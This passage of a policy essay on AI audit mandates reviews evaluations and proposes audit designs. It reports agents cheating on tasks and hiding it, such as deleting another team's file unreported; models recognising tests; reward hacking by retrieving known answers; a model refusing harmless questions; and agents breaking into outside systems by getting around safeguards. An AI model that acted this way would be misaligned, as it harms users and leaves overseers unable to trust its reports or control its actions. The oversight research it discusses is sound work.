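Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but their reasoning differed. When Opus 5.5 held back, it was mostly on the grounds that an attack would be harmful or outside the rules. GPT-5.5's reasons were mostly practical obstacles, such as steps it couldn't complete, so a more capable but otherwise similar model might have attacked.

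Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected far more often that the exercise was a test of their conduct. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of conduct 45% of the time. The question may have prompted some of those answers, but the difference shows how much measured evaluation awareness depends on the method.

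The researchers therefore can't say how much of the improvement comes from better training. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about this. Both explanations could be partly right, and a lower attack rate in the test is consistent with either.

A different kind of suspicion can make a model look worse than it is, because a model that concludes the websites and people it encounters are fake may do things it would never do to real ones. GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% may not reflect what it would do on the real internet. But Mythos 5 attacked a real person while describing that person as simulated, so Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks nothing is real.

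More realistic tests can reduce the problem. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research, using scenarios that the models couldn't reliably distinguish from records of real use. They found no confirmed sabotage. This is more informative than finding none in a test the models could easily recognize, but it applies only to the models and kind of work they examined, and later models may be able to recognize such scenarios as tests.

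### How often do agents cheat on ordinary tasks?

Most companies will never ask a model to break into a network, so cheating on everyday work may matter more to them. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a test of how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

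In one example, an agent had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report doing so. A check that measured only free space would have counted this as a success.

Cheating rates varied widely among the 20 models. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which the same developer released within a week of Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 18.6% of runs, so a developer's name is not a reliable guide to how often a model cheats.

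Small differences, such as GPT-6.2 Sol's 1.1% versus GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8%, are probably not meaningful. An average over 25 scenarios also doesn't show where the cheating happens. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, the same as a model that cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario. The first model would be a bad choice for a company whose work resembled the scenario where it always cheated.

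Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them. But its ranking is based on simulated work, and the published rates don't show how often the cheating would have hurt anyone. Deleting a file that another team needs is worse than skipping an unnecessary step, but each could count as one run with cheating.

Cheating can also distort tests of ability. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a check of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a set of programming problems. An AI reviewer judged that in 63% of the successful attempts the model had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. A score that is too high errs on the side of caution when an auditor is checking whether a model is dangerous, but it creates dangerous overconfidence when the auditor is checking whether the model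 can be trusted to do a job.

### Right once or right every time?

Even a test run honestly can make a model look more dependable than it is, because most tests count how often the model gets a question right on a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) has 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. They are divided into 136 groups of four close variants. The researchers ran each question six times and used the results to calculate how often a model would get all four questions in a group right four times in a row, for 16 correct answers out of 16.

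| Model | Right on one try | Right on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on one try but by 29.4 points when it has to be right every time. (About four of those points come from Opus 5.5 refusing to answer harmless questions.)

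An auditor can find consistent errors by asking many different questions once, but has to repeat questions to find random ones. Nearly all of GPT-6.2 Astra's errors fall on the same few questions. If its errors were random, it would get all 16 attempts at a question right only about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶), and it does much better than that. Across all 18 models, though, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong.

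The questions probably make the models look less reliable than they are on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development and that at least three of four people had answered correctly. People also made mistakes on these questions, getting 90.8% right on the original version of each group. Misread images caused 73% of the models' wrong answers, which matters little to a company that uses a model only for text.

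The study measured accuracy, a kind of behaviour, rather than harm, and errors like miscounting mugs don't hurt anyone. But the same arithmetic applies to anything that has to work every time. If a safeguard blocks 97% of dangerous requests and its failures are random, someone who tries 16 times has about a 39% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.97¹⁶).

### Reports from actual use

Researchers need records of real use to learn whether test results predict how models behave with customers. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, has collected 3,607 public reports from users whose AI agents misbehaved. Severe harm appears in 3.4% of the reports, and another 17.1% describe damage that was costly to repair. About 43% involve agents that did more than the user wanted, and 6% involve cheating to get a good result. An AI model assigned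 these categories, which overlap.

This is the only evidence here that concerns harm in ordinary use, but nobody has verified the reports, and people are more likely to post about a deleted database than about a small mistake. The reports also don't include how many tasks each model had done, so researchers can't use them to calculate a rate or check Gray Swan's ranking against real use. A model with 1,000 reports from 100 million tasks would have a tenth as many reports per task as one with 100 reports from a million tasks, yet it would look ten times worse in a simple count.

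## How could an AI audit mandate be designed to reduce harm?

Regulators can't yet work out from test scores or user reports how often AI systems hurt people, so a legislature that requires audits has to design the mandate partly to measure this. The best-supported changes to current laws are to stop developers from choosing their own auditors and to have someone else repeat part of each audit. There is less evidence for unannounced checks, minimum standards, a duty to fix what auditors find, and full reports for regulators, but each addresses a way earlier mandates failed. Nobody has tried all these measures together on AI developers.

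Catastrophes are too rare for regulators to judge a mandate by counting them, so regulators will have to use leading indicators and then check whether those indicators predict real incidents.

### Four depths of audit

The most detailed current proposal comes from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy chief, founded this nonprofit to promote independent audits, according to Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe four levels of audit:

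| Level | What the auditor does | What the auditor could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tests one system for a few weeks and mostly trusts what the company says | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 | Spends months repeating some of the company's tests, reading records and interviewing staff | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
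| 3 | Monitors the company for years, with full access to its models | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Checks continuously for deliberate deception and inspects at short notice | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are loose estimates. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible.

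The Illinois audit doesn't exactly match any of these levels. The auditor examines the company's internal controls, as in a level 2 audit, but doesn't have to test a model, which even level 1 requires. The companies it covers are large enough to easily afford a level 2 audit.

The levels describe how thoroughly an auditor investigates, but there is little evidence on whether more thorough audits prevent harm. Outside testing can lead developers to fix problems. Brundage and colleagues point out that British and American government testers found safety problems that developers fixed before release.

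### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

Under a pooled system, each developer would pay a levy into a fund. The regulator would choose an auditor at random from a list of qualified auditors, and the fund would pay the auditor a fixed fee. Auditors could then write harsh reports without losing a client.

This change has the strongest evidence of the six, because false reports fell by about 80% in Gujarat's randomised trial. But the trial also introduced back-checks and better pay, so the effect of random assignment alone is unknown. The extra cost should be modest, because the main new expense is an office to run the fund. Eight developers paying $1.2 million each would spend $9.6 million a year on audits, but they would have to pay for audits under the current system too.

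The main objection to assigning auditors by lottery is that they have different expertise. A lottery might send specialists in biological weapons to assess a company's defences against hackers. Brundage and colleagues expect many audits to need several organisations, with a lead auditor that takes responsibility for the result. The regulator could choose the lead auditor by lottery and require it to bring in specialists.

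Most current proposals don't go as far as requiring a pooled fund to pay auditors. Brundage and colleagues list regulator-run funds, industry levies, and payments by insurers or business customers as alternatives, but they don't choose one because there is little evidence on which works best. Only at level 3 and above do they require someone other than the developer to pay. Anthropic has proposed that government explore pooled or public funding for evaluators, according to a July 2026 California State Assembly analysis. In December 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would each hire an external auditor by the end of the month. The pledge is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

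Having insurers pay for audits is an attractive alternative, because an insurer that covers the damage wants an accurate audit. But an insurer's losses stop at the policy limit. If a catastrophe costs $50 billion and the policy pays at most $1 billion, the insurer bears only 2% of the damage. Insurers are therefore better suited to paying for audits of ordinary failures than of catastrophic ones. Brundage and colleagues also expect insurance to help mainly with everyday operational risks.

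### Repeat tests and surprise checks

Gujarat's back-checks covered 20% of readings. With only eight AI audits a year, 20% would be one or two audits, so it would be better to repeat some tests in every audit. Suppose an audit contains 50 tests, and a second team repeats ten of them, chosen at random after the auditor has reported. If the auditor invented five results, the second team would have about a 69% chance of repeating at least one of those tests. If the auditor invented ten, the chance would be about 92%.

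AI test results vary from run to run, so a mismatch does not prove dishonesty. If the auditor reports 6 failures in 300 runs and the second team finds 9, the difference could easily be due to chance. If the second team finds 30, something is wrong. Both teams need to test the same version of the model with the same settings.

Repeating a fifth of the tests would add about a fifth to the cost of testing, but proportionally less to the cost of the whole audit, because nobody has to repeat the interviews. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar check, in which a separate auditor with equivalent access repeats an audit. They also want a body to oversee AI auditors, modelled on the PCAOB, which inspects American financial auditors. The main objection to back-checks is that a second team using a bad test will get the same misleading result, as would have happened with the cantaloupe farm's checklist.

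Auditors may accurately test a system that customers never use. Developers often change a product's filters, tools and instructions without changing the underlying model, and any of these changes can make the product more dangerous. A mandate could require surprise checks, in which testers use ordinary customer accounts on random dates and compare their results with the audit's.

There is good evidence that firms exploit predictable tests. American air was cleaner on scheduled monitoring days, and Volkswagen's cars met emissions limits only in laboratory tests. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) use the term "Volkswagen problem" for the challenge of making AI safety tests deception-proof. We don't know how much surprise checks would reduce harm from AI.

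Surprise checks through customer accounts would cost little beyond staff and computing time, but testers would need legal protection, because companies' terms of service can forbid this kind of probing. Testers also can't use customer accounts to check models that a developer uses only internally. Inspectors would have to visit the company to check those, and Brundage and colleagues reserve short-notice inspections for level 4, but a regulator could start checking public products before a developer reaches that level. A model might still recognise a test even if its developer doesn't, so testers should base their scenarios on records of real use.

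### A floor under developers' own frameworks

An audit that checks a developer against its own framework can't show that the framework is too weak. A minimum standard would set a level of risk that no covered developer may exceed, regardless of what is in its framework.

A minimum standard for AI would probably help if the test measured something close to the harm, but could otherwise waste a lot of effort. The best precedent is the juice rule, which required a 100,000-fold reduction in the most relevant harmful microbe and seems to have prevented illness. Under the poultry limits, by contrast, contamination fell for years without a matching fall in illness.

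The largest drawback would be delay to useful products that fail the test, including safe ones that fail by mistake. The main objection is that nobody knows how to write good standards yet. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that evaluations that measure what assessors intend are notoriously hard to build, and that there is little agreement on the key risks.

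A legislature could start with one or two risks that have workable tests, rather than set pass marks for every risk at once. For the first year, it could require every developer to run the same tests and publish the results, with no pass mark. The regulator would then know what scores are normal before deciding what score is unacceptable.

Some proposals go further than Illinois. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory third-party testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the others. Under his plan, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed to meet high safety standards. A federal discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would require licensed auditors to assess twice a year whether a developer's framework is adequate and whether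 the developer follows it. This would expose an obviously weak framework, but without a common limit on acceptable risk, two auditors could accept very different levels.

In July 2026, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would require audits and override state laws imposing new obligations on frontier developers in areas such as auditing and incident reporting. OpenAI supports the bill (CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*), but it had not advanced by September (MLex, 2026).

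### Getting from a finding to a repair

A developer can publish an audit report that identifies a dangerous fault and still not fix it. Illinois requires auditors to include any recommendations for better compliance in their reports, but it doesn't list ignoring a recommendation as a violation. A duty to correct faults would require the developer to fix them by a deadline and the auditor to test the repairs, and would restrict the product if a repair failed.

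Moderate evidence supports requiring companies to fix the faults that auditors find. In a California trial, random workplace inspections reduced injuries, and inspectors could cite and fine employers. But the trial didn't compare inspections that required repairs with inspections that only reported faults, so the benefit of requiring repairs is uncertain. The time a repair takes depends on the fault, since rewriting an instruction takes an afternoon and retraining a model can take months.

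If every finding forces companies to act, they may also dispute findings more, and auditors may leave out small faults to avoid those disputes. The law could reduce this problem by setting deadlines according to severity. A fault that lets users get help with a weapon might require restrictions within a day, while a missing signature could wait until the next audit.

Regulators can enforce such a duty only if they know what the auditor found, so they should receive the full report directly from the auditor, before the developer redacts anything. In the peanut case, regulators had no right to see what Nestlé's auditors had found. Direct evidence that full reports reduce harm is weaker, since regulators can ignore full reports too. Gujarat's pollution board received every audit for years but reviewed them only cursorily.

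The costs are hiring officials who can understand the reports and storing them securely. The main objection is security. A complete audit might describe exactly how to defeat a model's safeguards, and a state office holding several audits would be an obvious target for spies. Officials could read the most sensitive pages on the developer's premises, as auditors in Illinois may already have to, and keep only a record of the faults and deadlines.

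Brundage and colleagues would give full reports to a company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Anthropic's proposal relies more on publicity. Its evaluators would see an unredacted risk report, publish a review of it, and say whether the redactions were appropriate. They would have to keep trade secrets but would otherwise be mostly free to criticise the company. Public reviews would help even where the regulator is weak, and officials could still have full access.

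### How little a clean record can prove

After 300 clean runs, a model's failure rate could still be about 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million uses. That limit is the failure rate p that would produce a clean record in n independent runs only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The auditor would need about three million clean runs to bring the limit down to one in a million. At 50 cents each, those runs would cost $1.5 million, and a run in which an agent works for hours costs far more.

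The formula also assumes that each run provides new information. If the 300 runs consist of 30 scenarios repeated ten times, and the model always behaves the same way in a given scenario, the auditor effectively has only 30 observations and the limit is close to 10%.

Counting real incidents has a similar problem. Suppose researchers compare two equal periods, before and after a mandate, and want an 80% chance of detecting a given fall at the usual 5% significance level. If incidents are independent, the number they need in the earlier period is roughly

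(1.96 + 0.84)² / [2(1 − √r)²]

where r is the later rate divided by the earlier one. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. For a 30% fall, r is 0.7 and the answer is about 147 incidents.

| Fall in incidents | Incidents needed in the earlier period | Length of that period at 4 a year | Length at 400 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46 | 11 years | 6 weeks |
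| 30% | 147 | 37 years | 4 months |
| 10% | 1,490 | 373 years | 4 years |

The later period has to be just as long, so at four incidents a year researchers would need about 74 years of data across both periods to detect a 30% fall. AI models change every few months, so the comparison would be meaningless long before then. If one fault causes several incidents, researchers would need even more data.

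The last column shows why leading indicators are attractive. Near misses, such as an agent's failed attempt to break into a computer, may be a hundred times as common as serious incidents, so researchers can detect a change in them within months.

### Do the indicators predict harm?

A regulator could easily choose a leading indicator that is only weakly related to harm. To check, researchers should compare systems with good and bad readings over the same amount of use. If systems with bad readings cause twice as many incidents, the formula above implies that researchers would need about 46 incidents in that group and 23 in the other. They could collect that many minor incidents, such as deleted files or small unauthorised purchases, if developers reported them consistently.

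An indicator that predicts harm may stop doing so once it becomes a target, because developers might train a model to pass the test without changing its behaviour elsewhere. Researchers should therefore repeat the comparison every year or so, and also check whether incidents fall when the indicator falls. The poultry limits failed that second check.

For catastrophes, there are no past cases to compare with the indicator. Researchers can only validate it on smaller harms of the same kind and assume that the relationship holds for larger ones. That assumption is fairly plausible for cyberattacks, because a major attack would start with many of the same steps as a minor one. It is much less plausible for biological weapons, where there are hardly any small incidents to study. A regulator may still have to use an unvalidated indicator there, but it should tell the public so.

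### A worked example: agents that break into outside systems

Suppose a regulator wants to prevent AI agents from breaking into computers they have no permission to use. MLex reports that OpenAI's agents have already done this during cybersecurity tests, getting around safeguards and accessing outside systems. The company called the incident a "warning shot". All the numbers below are invented.

The indicator is how often an agent tries to break into an outside computer when its permitted route to a goal is blocked and a forbidden one is open. An auditor drawn from the pool runs 3,000 independent scenarios on the product that customers use, through ordinary accounts. The outside computers are simulated, so a break-in harms nobody. A second team repeats 600 of the scenarios.

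The regulator has set a maximum rate of 0.5%, which would mean 15 attempts in 3,000 runs. Because of chance, a model with exactly 15 attempts could be somewhat above or below the limit, so the regulator fixes three outcomes in advance:

| Attempts in 3,000 runs | What the result supports | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | The rate is below 0.5% (95% confidence) | The agent keeps its internet access |
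| 9 to 22 | The rate could be above or below 0.5% | The agent may visit only approved sites while the auditor runs 6,000 new scenarios |
| 23 or more | The rate is above 0.5% (95% confidence) | The agent loses internet access until the developer fixes it and it passes a new test |

The regulator also has to set the number of extra runs beforehand. Otherwise a developer could keep asking for more tests until its model passed by chance.

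To decide whether 0.5% is a sensible limit, the regulator needs to know how often such situations arise in real use. Suppose customers give the agent a billion tasks a year, one task in 10,000 presents this kind of temptation, and one attempted break-in in 100 causes harm. Then

1,000,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 0.005 × 1/100 = 5 harmful break-ins a year

Every term in that calculation can be checked. Auditors can estimate the frequency of temptations from a random sample of customer logs, and incident reports show how many attempts cause harm. If the regulator expects five harmful break-ins and learns of fifty, the test is missing some of the risk, perhaps because the agent recognises the scenarios as tests or because real temptations are more common than the sample suggested. The regulator should then lower the limit or replace the test.

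### Finding out whether the mandate works

A legislature could build an evaluation into the law before the first audit. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe California's transparency law as a way to generate evidence for later policy, so that lawmakers don't have to choose between acting too early and waiting too long. They also think California needs to make sure companies report enough information about serious incidents.

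To tell whether audits reduce harm, researchers need measurements from before the mandate starts, because evidence about AI risks doesn't necessarily show whether audits work. Illinois could take these measurements in 2027, since its first audits aren't due until 2028. An independent team could run the same private tests on every covered model and count incidents per million tasks. If the state waits until 2028, it will have trouble measuring the mandate's effect, as the FDA did with its food rules after setting no measurable targets at the start.

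Researchers also need a comparison group. Comparing Illinois with other states won't work, because developers sell the same models everywhere. Assigning stricter audits to developers by lottery would be better, but the sample would be too small. If four of eight developers got stricter audits and the audits had no effect, every developer in one group would still do better than every developer in the other in 2 of the 70 possible draws. Any less complete separation would be hard to distinguish from chance.

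Randomising by release would be more informative. If eight developers each put out 12 new models or major updates a year, there would be 96 releases. All 96 would get the basic audit, and a lottery would pick 48 for repeat tests and surprise checks as well. After each release, the independent team would run the same 300-run test. If agents misbehaved in 4% of runs in the basic group and 2.8% in the other, there would be 576 failures against about 403. That is a large gap, but researchers would have to treat each release, rather than each run, as one data point, because runs of the same model tend to go wrong in the same way.

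A company's safety team might apply what it learned from a stricter audit to all its models, including those given lighter audits, which would make the stricter audits look less useful than they are. Some people will also object to giving half the releases less scrutiny. But if there are too few auditors to examine every release closely, some will get less scrutiny anyway, and choosing them by lottery would show whether the extra scrutiny helps.

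If a lottery is politically impossible, the law could phase in the stricter audits, starting with the largest developers. Researchers could then compare how test results change for developers already under the stricter audits and for those not yet under them, as long as the companies don't all improve early in anticipation. This would be weaker evidence than a lottery would provide, because large and small developers may follow different trends even without the stricter audits.

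Companies will hide near misses if reporting one leads to a fine. The law could protect a company from penalties based on its own prompt report, and protect employees who report what the company left out. It should still punish concealment and the failure to fix a known fault. Better reporting could hide a real fall in incidents, as it can with food poisoning. Auditors should therefore search a random sample of company logs to estimate the share of incidents that companies report.

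The state should publish the test results, the incident rates, the number of tasks they are based on, and how many faults developers fixed on time. It should also set a review date and decide in advance what would count as success. For example, the stricter audits could expire after three years unless they cut the rate of misbehaviour by at least 20% or the study was too small to detect a fall of that size.

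*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) also argues that assessments should cover both processes and outcomes, and be backed by empirical evidence that they work. Virginia and Connecticut have set up working groups and pilot programmes on auditing and independent verification, according to MLex. A June 2026 version of California's SB 813 would have allowed voluntary pilots to test whether its standards work. Such pilots can show whether a test is practical, but the volunteers may not be typical.

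### The case for a more modest mandate

The strongest practical objection to such a mandate is that there are too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised nonprofits and government institutes employ only a few hundred people full-time on frontier AI safety evaluation. Apollo Research, one of the best-known groups, had about 15 to 20 staff. If a level 2 audit takes ten people six months, eight audits would take 40 person-years, which is demanding but possible. Eighty would take 400, which is probably more than the whole field could supply.

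A broad mandate would therefore produce many poor audits, at least at first. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) describes a new proposal, the Assure Act, which would also extend the state's AI rules to more companies. Lawmakers who want deep audits should probably start with few companies and expand as more auditors qualify.

Security is also a reason to limit some of the reforms. If a lottery assigns a new auditor every year, five organisations instead of one will have seen a developer's secrets after five years. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have already stolen AI research from at least two frontier companies. Assigning each auditor for three years would reduce the exposure, but the auditor and the company would become more familiar with each other. Secure computing systems that let auditors run tests without copying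 the model could also help, but by January 2026 Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had tried one only on small AI systems that weren't in commercial use.

Writing specific tests into law is another problem. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, so a law that names a particular test could soon require auditors to measure something that no longer matters. It would be better for the law to name the harm and let a technical body choose the tests. That body would have to keep some questions the same from year to year to show whether models had improved or the test had become easier. It would also have to keep those questions secret and replace any that leaked.

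The California Chamber of Commerce objected that the seven commissioners in the June version of SB 813 would lack the expertise to understand every industry that uses AI. That criticism is fair for a commission that sets standards for everything from hospitals to banks, but weaker for a body that covers two or three catastrophic risks and can hire specialists.

Critics of test-based mandates also have a good argument for process audits, because many serious failures would never show up in a test of the model. An employee could carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. A company could test its public product carefully while its own staff use a more powerful version with fewer restrictions. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company. An auditor can find out who may copy the weights, whether the safety team can stop a release, and what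 happened the last time it tried. Where incidents are rare and good tests don't exist, these checks may provide the best evidence available, so replacing them with a test score could make a mandate worse.
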